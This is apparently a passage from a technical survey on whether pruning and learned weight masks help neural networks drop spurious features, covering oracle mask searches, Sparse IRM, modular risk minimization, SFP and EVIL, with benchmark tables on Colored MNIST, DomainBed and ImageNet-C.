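Extra weights help gradient descent get around barriers, but too many can stop the invariance penalties from favoring invariant features. The guarantee in Lin and colleagues' theorem applies once the network has as many hidden units as training examples. At that width, the final layer alone can fit any set of labels exactly, so the invariance penalties can be zero whichever features the network uses, as in the linear model of Zhou and colleagues.

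*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* bounds the IRMv1 penalty by a multiple of the total training loss, so the penalty weakens even before the loss reaches zero. Making the network smaller restores the penalty but brings back the barriers that trapped the networks trained from scratch.

Gradual pruning is a possible compromise because it starts with a dense network and ends with a sparse one. The network has to stay dense long enough to avoid poor solutions, but it must become sparse before it fits the training labels so closely that the penalty vanishes. None of these theorems guarantees that any point in training meets both conditions.

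## Oracle searches: does a good subnetwork exist in a biased network?

A better search would help only if networks that rely on a spurious feature contain a good subnetwork. An oracle search tests whether they do by using data from the test distribution to choose the mask. This can show what a better search might find, but it isn't a practical method, since anyone who had such data could train on it.

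### Learning a mask on frozen weights

Because a mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, a common approach is to learn the probability of keeping each weight. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) use this approach to find which weights of a trained network carry out a given task. They freeze the weights and give each weight wᵢ a score lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping it to σ(lᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each score starts at about 2.2, which makes the probability 0.9. Training then repeats three steps.

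1. For each weight, draw two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1, and compute sᵢ = σ((lᵢ − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂))/τ). The temperature τ is 1 in their experiments.
2. Set bᵢ to 1 if sᵢ is above ½ and to 0 otherwise, and run the network with the weights bᵢwᵢ.
3. Add the penalty α Σᵢ lᵢ to the loss on the task, and change the scores by gradient descent.

The formula in step 1, called the Gumbel-sigmoid, makes bᵢ equal to 1 with probability exactly σ(lᵢ). Since bᵢ jumps between 0 and 1, step 3 replaces its gradient with that of sᵢ, an approximation called the straight-through estimator.

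For example, suppose a weight of 0.5 has a score of 2.20, and the random numbers are U₁ = 0.3 and U₂ = 0.6. Then ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂) is 0.86, so sᵢ = σ(1.34) = 0.79 and the network keeps the weight for this step. If the derivative of the loss with respect to bᵢwᵢ is 2, the derivative with respect to bᵢ is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying this by the slope of the sigmoid, 0.79 × 0.21, gives a derivative of 0.16 with respect to the score. Adding the α term, with α = 0.01, brings the total to 0.17. A gradient step of size 1 then lowers the score to 2.03 and the probability of keeping the weight from 0.90 to 0.88.

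The penalty pushes every score down equally, so a weight stays in the mask only if the task loss keeps pushing its score back up. At the end of training, the mask keeps the weights with σ(lᵢ) above ½. Most of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 by then, so the threshold matters little. The final mask has to be binary because fractional entries could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

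Csordás and colleagues trained a network to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that specified the operation. They then learned a mask using only addition problems. The masked network still added correctly, but when the input specified multiplication, it returned the sum 99% of the time.

### The functional lottery ticket hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues applied this probe to spurious features. They trained networks on the ten-class FullColoredMNIST, where the digit is the invariant feature and color is the spurious one. They used four objectives: ERM, IRM, REx and GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group of examples. They then froze the weights and learned a mask from data with the same distribution as the test set. They found unbiased subnetworks even in networks that relied on color.

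The functional lottery ticket hypothesis holds that the full network contains a subnetwork whose structure allows better OOD performance, whereas the original lottery ticket hypothesis is about in-distribution accuracy. The functional version is partly motivated by a result that a sparse linear classifier can match an ordinary one in-distribution and do better OOD when the spurious feature has enough dimensions.

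To test the hypothesis, they reset the weights that survived the oracle mask to their initial values and retrained the subnetwork. It generalized better than the full network. They also report that the structure does not depend on which spurious relationship holds between colors and digits.

The retraining result shows that a suitable structure can prevent ordinary training from learning the spurious feature. If the mask cuts the connections that carry color, training cannot restore them. But the mask came from test data, so the result does not show that one could find this structure using only the training data. Zhang and colleagues propose a practical version, modular risk minimization, which learns the mask from the training data.

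### How much accuracy a mask can recover

Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing surgeon*, measured how much an oracle mask can improve a biased network. They used Biased MNIST, which pairs each digit with a background color. The pairing holds for between 99% and 99.9% of the 60,000 training images, but color and digit are unrelated in the test set. They trained a small convolutional network, froze it, and learned a mask from 36,000 images in which color and digit were also unrelated.

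Their mask search works much like the one above, but its objective also penalizes masks that allow the background color to be predicted from the network's last hidden layer. An auxiliary classifier is trained to make this prediction. One version of the search masks individual weights, and another masks whole filters, the units of a convolutional network.

| Training images with the expected color | Test accuracy, no mask | Weights masked | Filters masked |
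|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.5% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 99.5% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| 99.7% | 46.0% | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| 99.9% | 10.0% | 22.3% | 19.9% |

In the third row, the original network misclassifies more than half of the test images. Deleting 36% of its weights, without changing the others, raises its accuracy to 89%. The auxiliary classifier predicts the color almost perfectly before masking, but with 28% accuracy afterward (chance is 10%).

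The search fails in the last row, where only about 60 training images have an unexpected color. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a good subnetwork may not exist in this case. A successful search proves that a good subnetwork exists by producing it, but a failed search may have missed one.

Another experiment by Nahon and colleagues shows that this can happen. In Multi-Color MNIST, the left and right halves of the background have different colors, and both colors correlate with the digit. Averaged over the four combinations of expected and unexpected colors, the original network's accuracy was 58.9% and the masked network's was 36.4%. A mask that kept every weight would have scored 58.9%, so the search missed at least one mask that was more accurate than the one it found.

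The penalty on color information may be part of the reason. On Biased MNIST with 99% expected colors, increasing the penalty weight from 10 to 200 lowered the masked network's accuracy from 97.8% to 23.3%. Nahon and colleagues used a weight of 10 in all their other experiments, which may have been too high for the harder datasets. The Multi-Color mask removed the dependence on color, but the remaining network was not good at recognizing digits. Its accuracy was between 35% and 40% for all four combinations of expected and unexpected colors. On images where both colors were unexpected, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 35.9%.

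### Masks on random weights

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so these successes do not establish that the biased networks had already learned shape and that the mask merely removed color. Consider a unit with a random weight from every pixel. If a mask keeps only the positive weights where a handwritten 1 usually has ink and only the negative weights where it usually has none, the unit becomes a crude detector of 1s, although the values of its weights were never trained.

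This also works in large networks. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan and colleagues (2019) searched for masks on a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier. They found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its accuracy on ImageNet.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed that for any ReLU network with l layers and bounded weights, a random network with 2l layers and enough width contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. The basic idea is that a large supply of random numbers contains good approximations to any number we want. For example, a random number between −1 and 1 has a 1% chance of lying within 0.01 of 0.5, so if we draw 500 of them, the chance that at least one is that close is over 99%.

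Even before training, a wide enough network contains a subnetwork that approximates a network that classifies digits by shape alone. The existence of a good subnetwork therefore does not by itself show that training taught the network about shape.

This objection applies especially to colored digits. Zhou, Lan and colleagues also learned masks on random weights in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), and Csordás and colleagues note that these masks worked best on MNIST and less well on harder tasks.

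Csordás and colleagues checked whether their masks changed what the network computed. They applied each mask to only the early or only the late layers. If the mask had created a new computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. In almost every case, accuracy fell only a little. The exception was a very large network with its early layers masked, where accuracy fell further but stayed well above chance. Repeated searches on the same network also selected nearly the same weights, with an average overlap of 93%.

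Neither check establishes whether an oracle search finds an existing computation or creates a new one. Csordás and colleagues learned their masks on subsets of the training data, where the best strategy was to keep a computation that the network already performed well. An oracle search rewards accuracy on data that the original network handles badly, so creating a new computation can improve the score more.

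### A control for the two explanations

A control experiment could distinguish a mask that uncovers learned features from one that creates them. It would run the same search, with the same data and architecture, on three networks:

- The first is the biased network.
- The second has random weights.
- The third has learned to predict the label from colored backgrounds without digits, so it has trained weights but has never seen a digit's shape.

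If the biased network yielded much better subnetworks than the other two, it must have learned something useful about shape during training. If all three yielded equally good subnetworks, the search itself would explain their performance.

The closest experiment is probably one by Nahon and colleagues, who stopped training on Biased MNIST at different times and searched for a mask at each point. Their earliest checkpoint came after 10 batches, a sixtieth of one pass through the data. The network could already identify the color perfectly, but no search during the first pass found useful information about the digits. After ten passes, masking raised test accuracy from 16.7% to 46.4%, and after complete training the masked network reached about 98%. If the search could build a digit classifier from arbitrary weights, it should also have succeeded at the early checkpoints.

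The results for different color strengths support the same conclusion. The search reached 97.8% when 1% of the training images had unexpected colors, but only 22.3% when 0.1% did. The architecture and the amount of unbiased data were the same in each case, so the difference must come largely from what the frozen networks had learned.

Masking whole filters also gives the search less freedom to create features that the network didn't already have. De Moura Matos and colleagues count 531,210 weights in this architecture but only 240 filters. A search with 240 on-or-off choices did about as well as one that could remove almost any weight, which suggests that many of the filters already responded to shape.

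The early checkpoints are still an imperfect substitute for the random network in the control. The search could not alter the final classifier, which had by then learned to predict the digit from color and might not have correctly used any good shape detectors the search assembled in earlier layers. The penalty on color information may also have been too strong for a barely trained network, and the random networks that contain good subnetworks are usually much wider. The evidence therefore suggests that the Biased MNIST networks that saw enough unexpected colors had learned the features found in their good subnetworks, but it does not rule out some contribution from the search.

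Pretraining makes the other results harder to interpret. Nahon and colleagues also used Corrupted-CIFAR10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, each usually shown with its own image defect, such as blur or fog. When 99.5% of the training images had the expected defect, deleting 7% of the weights raised test accuracy from 20.5% to 51.6%. But the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognize the objects before it saw any biased data. The control for this dataset would also need to include the pretrained network without the biased training.

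### Retraining only the last layer

Another way to look for invariant features is to keep the whole network and retrain only its last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) do this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They conclude that this is enough to make the network robust, so ordinary training can produce good invariant features even when the network's predictions rely on spurious ones.

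For example, suppose shape and color are each +1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of

shape + 3 · color.

Color always determines the prediction because its weight is larger. But the representation also contains shape, so a new last layer can give shape a weight of 1 and color a weight of 0.

Fitting the last layer is also much more limited than searching for a mask over the whole network. It is usually a convex problem, and it can only combine existing features linearly. It can't assemble a new shape detector out of earlier weights, so its success is better evidence that the network already computes something useful.

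The evidence still needs a control for features that did not come from the biased training. On simple images such as digits, even random features can support a fairly accurate linear classifier. Image classifiers for Waterbirds usually start from ImageNet weights, so the features they use to recognize birds may predate the biased training.

A network can also contain an invariant feature that no mask on its last layer can isolate. Let the last hidden layer have two outputs,

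h₁ = shape + color, h₂ = color,

and let the network predict the sign of h₁ + h₂. A new last layer can compute h₁ − h₂, which is exactly the shape. A mask can only keep h₁, h₂ or both, and color contributes to the result in each case. Masking earlier weights might stop color from reaching h₁, if separate weights carry it there. Nahon and colleagues search the earlier layers for this reason, because information about the spurious feature may be spread over many outputs of the last hidden layer.

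Later work has tried to reduce the extra information that last-layer retraining needs. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* uses fewer labels for the spurious feature, and *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) aims to use none. Even without these labels, last-layer retraining still needs data that distinguish the two kinds of feature.

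### The same search with biased data

Oracle searches show that some biased networks contain good subnetworks, and last-layer retraining makes it plausible that those networks often learned the invariant features during training. Neither method shows how to find these subnetworks without data that break the spurious correlation.

To test how much the oracle data matter, De Moura Matos and colleagues ran the search method of Nahon and colleagues on biased training data instead. The network, trained on Biased MNIST with 99% expected colors, scored 88.9% at test without a mask, while the resulting subnetwork scored 80.6%. The same method had reached 97.8% with unbiased data in the original experiment, so the algorithm could find a good mask in this architecture, but with biased data it found a worse one.

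A sparsity penalty can make this problem worse. Csordás and colleagues showed this on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into a sequence of moves. They first trained networks on examples of every kind, including combinations of "jump" with other words, and then learned masks from a training set that contained "jump" only by itself. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, although the original networks had learned them. In one network, the mask had removed almost half of the last-layer weights that produce the "jump" move.

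The penalty removes weights that aren't needed to classify the search data, even if they will be needed for the test data. In Biased MNIST, color is enough to classify 99% of the training images, so a search on those images gains little by keeping the weights that recognize shape.

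## Controlled experiments: searching with training data alone

Without data that break the spurious correlation, a mask search needs other information to identify which features to drop. Some methods compare labeled training environments, while others estimate which training examples are biased. Some search for a mask only after training a dense network, and others keep the network sparse throughout training.

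### Pruning after training and pruning throughout

Modular risk minimization (MRM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, prunes after training.

1. Train the full network.
2. Freeze its weights and learn a mask from the training data, using the Gumbel-sigmoid technique of the oracle searches.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrain the subnetwork.

MRM can use ERM, IRM or REx as its objective. With ERM, it adds only a preference for fewer weights to ordinary training. With IRM or REx, it also adds a penalty based on comparing the training environments.

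Sparse IRM, from Zhou and colleagues, has no dense stage. It gives each weight i a probability sᵢ of being kept, and these probabilities can add up to at most a budget K. In the experiments, K was half the number of weights.

1. Draw a batch of examples from every training environment, and draw a random mask from the current probabilities.
2. Compute the loss of the masked network, including the IRM or REx penalty.
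3. Change the weights and the probabilities by gradient descent.
4. If the probabilities add up to more than K, subtract the same amount from all of them until they add up to K, keeping each one between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 1. When training ends, draw one final mask.

Suppose there are four weights, the budget is 2, and a gradient step has produced the values 1.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 2. A weight therefore keeps a high probability only if it lowers the penalized loss more than competing weights do. A weight with a probability of 0.1 still appears in a tenth of the masks, so its probability can rise again if it becomes useful later in training.

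### Colored MNIST at increasing width

Zhou and colleagues compared these methods on the two-class Colored MNIST, training small networks with hidden layers of 64 to 640 units on 50,000 images. Sparse ERM, which has no invariance penalty, is their control for sparsity alone. The last row gives an upper bound, from ERM on images without the spurious color.

| Test accuracy (%) | Width 64 | Width 160 | Width 256 | Width 640 |
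|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.9 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| Sparse ERM | 15.0 | 20.2 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 60.2 |
| MRM with the IRM penalty | 62.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| ERM without the color cue | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |

At width 640, sparsity added less than one point to ERM but 13 points to IRM. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which ERM uses color when limited to one feature.

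Widening the network helped ERM slightly, but IRM's accuracy peaked at 160 units and then fell by 8 points. The decline was larger with less data. With 20,000 training images, IRM fell from 62.4% at width 160 to 36.8% at width 640. MRM delayed the decline but did not prevent it, reaching 66.2% at width 256 and 53.6% at width 640. Sparse IRM kept improving with width, reaching 68.5%. (The paper's text mentions gaps of up to 40 points, but the largest in its tables is this 32-point gap between sparse IRM and IRM.) The REx penalty produced the same pattern.

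The linear theory predicts that IRM will decline when models can memorize their training labels, but it doesn't explain why Sparse IRM avoids this decline. At width 640 the network has about 661,000 weights, so Sparse IRM keeps about 330,000, or more than six for every training image. The theorem assumes a much tighter sparsity budget. A dense network of width 256 has only about 166,000 weights, half as many as Sparse IRM keeps, yet IRM scored only 66.1% with it, so the number of remaining weights can't be the whole reason for the gain.

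Part of the gain may come from the random masks themselves. Changing the mask at every step makes it harder for the network to memorize individual images, much like dropout, which switches off random units during training. Zhou and colleagues do not report results for dense IRM with dropout, which would have been a useful comparison.

A smaller experiment also found that sparsity adds little to ERM. Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, learn a mask during training with two penalties on how the connections are arranged. If πᵢ is the mask value of connection i, the penalties are

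S₁ = Σ (Σᵢ πᵢ)² and S₂ = Σ √(Σᵢ πᵢ²),

where the outer sums run over the units of the network and the inner sums over each unit's outgoing connections. Suppose that two units have two outgoing connections each and the mask keeps two of the four. If it keeps one per unit, both penalties are 2. If it keeps both connections of the same unit, S₁ rises to 4 and S₂ falls to 1.41. S₁ thus spreads connections over many units, while S₂ favors removing whole units. Ashok and colleagues hypothesize that the units that survive are the ones that are useful in every environment, but neither penalty compares environments.

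On their version of Colored MNIST, the penalties raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2% with ERM, and from 67.7% to 71.9% with IRM. Switching from ERM to IRM raised accuracy by more than 30 points, about ten times as much as the mask did.

### How pruning after training can lose the invariant feature

Zhou and colleagues attribute MRM's decline to its dense first stage. By the end of that stage, a large network may fit the training labels almost entirely with spurious and random features. Suppose it predicts the sign of

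0.1 · shape + 3 · color,

where shape and color are each +1 or −1. Shape never changes the prediction. Magnitude pruning would delete the small weight on shape first. A learned mask with a sparsity penalty would probably delete it too, because the training loss hardly depends on it. Retraining cannot restore a deleted connection, so the final network has no access to shape even if the retraining objective would have favored it. In Sparse IRM, the penalty acts on the mask while the weights are still changing, before color has displaced everything else.

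The experiments on larger networks used a ResNet-18 with over ten million weights and two datasets made from photographs. Colored Object puts eight kinds of objects on colored backgrounds. CIFARMNIST joins a small photograph, which is the invariant feature, to an MNIST digit, which is the spurious one. The spurious feature matches the label 99.9% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test.

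| Test accuracy (%) | Colored Object | CIFARMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6 | 39.5 |
| Sparse ERM | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 72.5 | 51.3 |
| MRM with the IRM penalty | 58.4 | 56.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1 | 59.3 |
| Sparse IRM | 87.4 | 63.9 |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9 | 83.7 |

On Colored Object, MRM scored 14 points below plain IRM, as we would expect if the mask had cut off the objects' features. On CIFARMNIST it scored 5 points above IRM, so pruning after training does not always do this damage. Sparse IRM almost reached the upper bound on Colored Object but was 20 points below it on CIFARMNIST. Sparsity is not the only remedy, since Bayesian IRM, which limits overfitting in a different way, also beat plain IRM on both datasets.

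Sparse ERM fails here for a different reason than on Colored MNIST. The experimenters changed only 5% of the labels in Colored Object and 10% in CIFARMNIST, so the object predicts the training labels better than the background or digit does. If the network had room for only one feature, ERM would keep the object. But half of a ResNet-18 has room for both features, so the sparsity budget does not force ERM to drop the background or digit.

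These results don't directly show at which stage MRM lost the object features. The dense network may never have learned them well, or the mask search may have removed them. An oracle search on the same dense network could help distinguish these cases. The second explanation is plausible because last-layer retraining has succeeded on other datasets.

For Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues tested how much information about color the trained networks of width 640 retained. They made new images in which color was unrelated to the label, and trained a small classifier to predict the color from each network's representation of the images. The classifier identified the color correctly 89% of the time for IRM, 83% for MRM and 50% (chance) for Sparse IRM. Reversing an image's color also changed the Sparse IRM representation much less than the others. Sparse IRM had removed color almost completely.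 MRM had not, yet it was 9 points more accurate than IRM at test, so a network can retain information about color without relying on it much.

### Guessing which training examples are biased

IRM and REx need to know which environment each example came from. When nobody has recorded this, a method can try to infer which examples contain the spurious feature. Spurious Feature-targeted Pruning (SFP) infers this from the loss. *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network trained mostly on biased examples fits those examples first.

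1. During training, mark every example whose loss is below a threshold as probably biased.
2. For the marked examples, add a penalty on the output of the network's last feature layer.
3. Remove the parts of the network whose response to these examples has become weakest.

The threshold comes from a linear approximation of training. If a share p of the examples is biased and a share q = 1 − p is not, the threshold is the previous average loss minus

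q(p − q)(1 − σ),

where σ measures how much the features of the two groups overlap. With 70% biased examples, the threshold is at most 0.12 below the average loss. Using the formula requires an estimate of the share of biased examples, which is usually unknown in a real dataset. An example can also have a low loss because the digit is unusually clear, and the penalty weakens the network's response to everything in a marked image, including its shape. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the penalty's strength that should let the network keep learning invariant features.

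The SFP experiments used the ten-class colored digits, objects with colored backgrounds, and objects in front of photographs of real places. All results in the table use ERM.

| Test accuracy (%) | Colored digits | Colored backgrounds | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2 | 59.2 | 27.4 |
| MRM | 81.0 | 60.7 | 26.7 |
| SFP | 84.3 | 61.0 | 28.4 |
| ERM trained on unbiased data | 94.0 | 75.8 | 45.5 |

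SFP closed 69% of the accuracy gap between ERM and unbiased training on the digits, but only 11% with colored backgrounds and 6% with real scenes. MRM slightly lowered accuracy on the scenes. The best combined result was also on the digits, where SFP with REx reached 93.4%, compared with 87.8% for REx alone. The table gives no error margins, so SFP's one-point gain on the scenes could be noise.

It is also unclear which version of MRM this comparison used. Wang and colleagues describe MRM as a search with full access to data from outside the training distribution, but as Zhang and colleagues describe it, only a variant labeled "Oracle" uses information about the test distribution.

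*Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* looks for biased examples with a separate network.

1. Train a network that is meant to pick up the bias, and collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
2. Treat these examples as the ones in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.
3. Freeze the weights of a trained network and learn a mask, balancing the influence of these examples against that of all the others.

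In two-class Colored MNIST, balancing can make shape more predictive than color. Color matches the label for 85% of the pooled training images and shape for 75%. Suppose the first network relies entirely on color. It misclassifies the 15% of images where color doesn't match the label, but shape still matches the label in 75% of those. If the misclassified images and the correctly classified ones get equal total weight, color matches the label 50% of the time and shape 75%, so the mask search can now reach higher accuracy by using shape instead of color.

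The same calculation shows how the method could fail. If the first network relied on shape, it would collect the images in which shape disagrees with the label. After balancing, shape would predict the label correctly half of the time and color 85% of the time, so the search would favor color more strongly than before. The method therefore depends on the assumption that a network learns the spurious feature first. SFP makes a similar assumption when it treats a low loss as a sign of bias. This is reasonable for colored digits, because color is much easier to learn than shape, but the training data cannot confirm that an easily learned feature is spurious.

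PruSC, from *Out of Spuriousity* (2024), also prunes a fully trained network without labels for the spurious feature, and needs little retraining afterward. The paper shows its effect on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to predict hair color. The dense network's representation clusters people without blond hair by the spurious attribute. These clusters remain after contrastive weight pruning, but PruSC mixes them and has higher accuracy on the worst group of examples. Like the oracle searches, this suggests that biased dense networks contain parts that use invariant features, and PruSC found them without unbiased data.

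### Using pruned weights to detect the environment

When environment labels are available, they can guide the mask directly. *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses them in a method called EVIL (Exploring Variant parameters for Invariant Learning). EVIL trains the kept weights to predict an image's label and uses the pruned weights to predict which environment the image came from.

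1. Train the dense network with ERM for 1,000 steps, then keep the largest weights.
2. Train the kept weights on the task, with or without an invariance penalty.
3. Every 300 steps, compute how strongly each kept weight affects the label loss and how strongly each pruned weight affects the loss for predicting the environment.
4. Drop the kept weights with the smallest gradients, and restore an equal number of pruned weights that also have the smallest gradients. Return to step 2.

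The number of weights exchanged starts at 20% of the kept weights and falls gradually to zero. The procedure resembles RigL, except that it restores weights because they carry little information about the environment, not because they would reduce the label loss. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, EVIL was more accurate than RigL on every dataset compared.

They justify the design with a simplified model in which invariant features always match the label and a mask entry changes only when its feature causes an error. An invariant feature never causes an error, so if the initial mask leaves it out, training never adds it back. The argument is weaker for real training because the usual classification loss also rewards confidence in correct answers, so restoring a reliable feature would lower the loss even if it corrected no errors.

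A more serious limitation is that a spurious feature does not always reveal which environment an image came from. In the two-class Colored MNIST, about half of the images in each training environment are red, and only the link between color and label differs. Color and shape agree in 70% of the images in one environment and 65% in the other, so the best guess at an image's environment is right only 52.5% of the time. Weights that detect color would therefore get little signal from the environment loss. The method should work better if, for example, brightness is the spurious feature and one hospital's scans are brighter than another's.

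### Selecting features instead of weights

All of these methods mask weights or channels throughout the network. Du and Banerjee instead select features only at the last layer, so their method also works with existing pretrained networks, and a user can swap sparse estimators without retraining the earlier layers. They report that it is more accurate than existing IRM methods, including Sparse IRM, and requires less computation.

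In graph data, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, the corresponding approach is to find a subgraph that determines the label in every environment and ignore the rest of the input. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) argues that extracting a subgraph may lose invariant information, much as a mask can cut off the shape of a digit. Its method instead trains a model to generate an invariant subgraph for each input, and the paper reports better results than existing methods for both whole graphs and individual nodes.

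### MRM and Sparse IRM on DomainBed

The colored datasets favor these methods because the experimenters planted a single spurious feature, recorded each image's environment, and made the environments very different. Color errors of 0.1% and 30%, as in Colored Object, make the variance that REx penalizes about nine times as large as in the two-class Colored MNIST. Environments in natural data may differ in many ways at once, or hardly differ in the feature that matters.

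Huang and colleagues ran MRM and Sparse IRM on DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets. Two consist of altered digits, and the other five contain photographs and other pictures, grouped into environments by features such as camera location or drawing style. Each test trains a network on all environments but one and measures its accuracy on the one left out. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the sparse methods removed 60% of its weights. The last column averages the published scores for the five datasets without digits.

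| Method | Average, all seven datasets | Average without digits |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, dense | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| MRM | 64.2% | 62.8% |
| Sparse IRM | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| EVIL | 66.2% | 65.2% |

Without the digits, MRM has no advantage over ordinary dense training and Sparse IRM gains less than one point. EVIL gains 2.3 points, but differences of this size are hard to interpret here. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the paper reports 83.3% for dense ERM in the main comparison, 84.2% when comparing architectures and 85.5% when comparing optimizers. The main comparison takes some of its dense results from earlier publications, so the sparse and dense networks may have been trained differently. The paper's ERM score on Colored MNIST, 34.2%, is also far below the 52.0% that ERM gets in DomainBed when models are selected on training environments.

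The effect of sparsity is also odd. Removing 20% of the weights gave averages of 59.0% for MRM and 60.3% for Sparse IRM, well below dense ERM, but removing 60% put both methods above it. A network that keeps 80% of its weights should be more like the dense one than a network that keeps 40%, so part of the difference may come from the training procedure.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much the gradient of each weight varies between environments, as a sign of sensitivity to distribution shift. The kept weights were almost as sensitive as the pruned ones in MRM and Sparse IRM, but much less sensitive in EVIL. The Sparse IRM result contrasts with the color test on Colored MNIST, where the method removed the spurious feature almost perfectly. The two results are compatible because the color test concerns one planted feature, while the gradients reflect every difference between environments.

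EVIL showed similar gains with CLIP, a larger model pretrained on images and captions. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised OOD accuracy from 61.3% to 62.5% on variants of ImageNet, from 35.0% to 37.4% on photographs from wildlife cameras, and from 39.2% to 41.2% on satellite images. In-distribution accuracy fell by less than one point each time. These comparisons did not include MRM or Sparse IRM, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on how EVIL chooses its mask.

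### Choosing settings without the test environment

Every method in this section requires choosing settings, such as the penalty weight, the budget and the length of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created the DomainBed benchmark, argued in 2020 that an OOD method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. On DomainBed, IRM and REx lost their advantage over ERM when they could not be tuned on test data.

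On Colored MNIST, ordinary validation selects color, as ERM does, because color is the more accurate feature in both training environments. Holding out one environment for validation leaves only one for training, so an invariance penalty has nothing to compare.

The results of Zhou and colleagues on a noisy ten-class version show the same conflict. At width 640, ERM reached 86.9% accuracy in training and 28.1% at test, while Sparse IRM reached 79.2% and 69.5%. Choosing between them by training accuracy would select ERM, despite its much lower test accuracy. The conflict also appears within a single method, IRM, where widening the network from 256 to 640 units raised training accuracy from 80.5% to 89.8% and lowered test accuracy from 65.0% to 57.5%.

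The papers differ in how clearly they report which data they used to choose their settings. Ashok and colleagues state that they trained and validated only on in-distribution data, which makes their modest gains more credible. Zhou and colleagues used the same penalty weight, 10,000, and the same budget on all four of their datasets, which left less room for tuning to each test set. But their number of passes through the data ranged from 50 to 1,500, and they do not say which data they used to choose it. Wang and colleagues do not name any validation data either. Huang and colleagues report test accuracy at the last training step, which avoids picking the best step afterward. They also found that their choices of how many weights to exchange and how often worked best among the values they tried, but they do not say which data they used for the comparison.

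Sparse IRM's performance can also depend on the budget, K. On DomainBed, Huang and colleagues obtained average accuracies for Sparse IRM of 60.3%, 63.7%, 64.8% and 61.7% after removing 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the weights. This 4.5-point range is several times the method's advantage over dense ERM at its best setting, so a poor choice of K would have turned a small gain into a loss. Zhou and colleagues write that Sparse IRM is not sensitive to K, but their published results all use one value.

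Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) later tried to supply the missing rule. They define an expansion function, which describes how much a feature's variation between training environments can grow in new environments. They prove bounds on OOD error that depend on this function and derive a model selection criterion that did significantly better than existing criteria on benchmark datasets. The criterion still relies on an assumption about the new environments, because training data alone is not enough to determine how much the variation will grow.

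Some benchmarks hide the problem by supplying validation data that resemble the test data. In the validation set of Waterbirds, the background no longer predicts the kind of bird. *Out of Spuriousity* warns that this may exaggerate the performance of methods that use labels for the spurious feature during validation. PruSC never uses these labels, and the paper reports that PruSC outperformed the other tested methods that don't use them.

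## Ordinary pruning of vision models, tested under shift

Pruning a vision model for size or speed does nothing to favor invariant features, but it can still change the model's OOD performance. Early studies disagreed on whether it helps or hurts. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruning made image classifiers much more sensitive to noise. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) found that a network with 95% of its weights removed handled noisy and blurred images better than the dense original.

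Both studies tested on corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet test photographs altered with noise, blur, fog, compression and similar defects, at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the basic version of these tests, the networks train only on clean images.

### Losses after gradual pruning

Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, gradually removing the smallest weights. They trained 30 networks at each sparsity level to separate the effect of pruning from chance. The table shows test accuracy on clean images and under four of the corruptions.

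| Test images | Dense | 70% of weights removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Defocus blur | 49.8% | 47.5% | 44.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% |

The paper reports losses relative to the dense network's accuracy, so the fall from 42.2% to 25.3% on impulse noise appears as a 40% loss. The network with 90% of its weights removed lost 4.1 percentage points on clean images, 4.0 to 6.0 points on nine of the twelve corruptions with published results, and 12.6 to 16.9 points on the other three, which were all types of noise.

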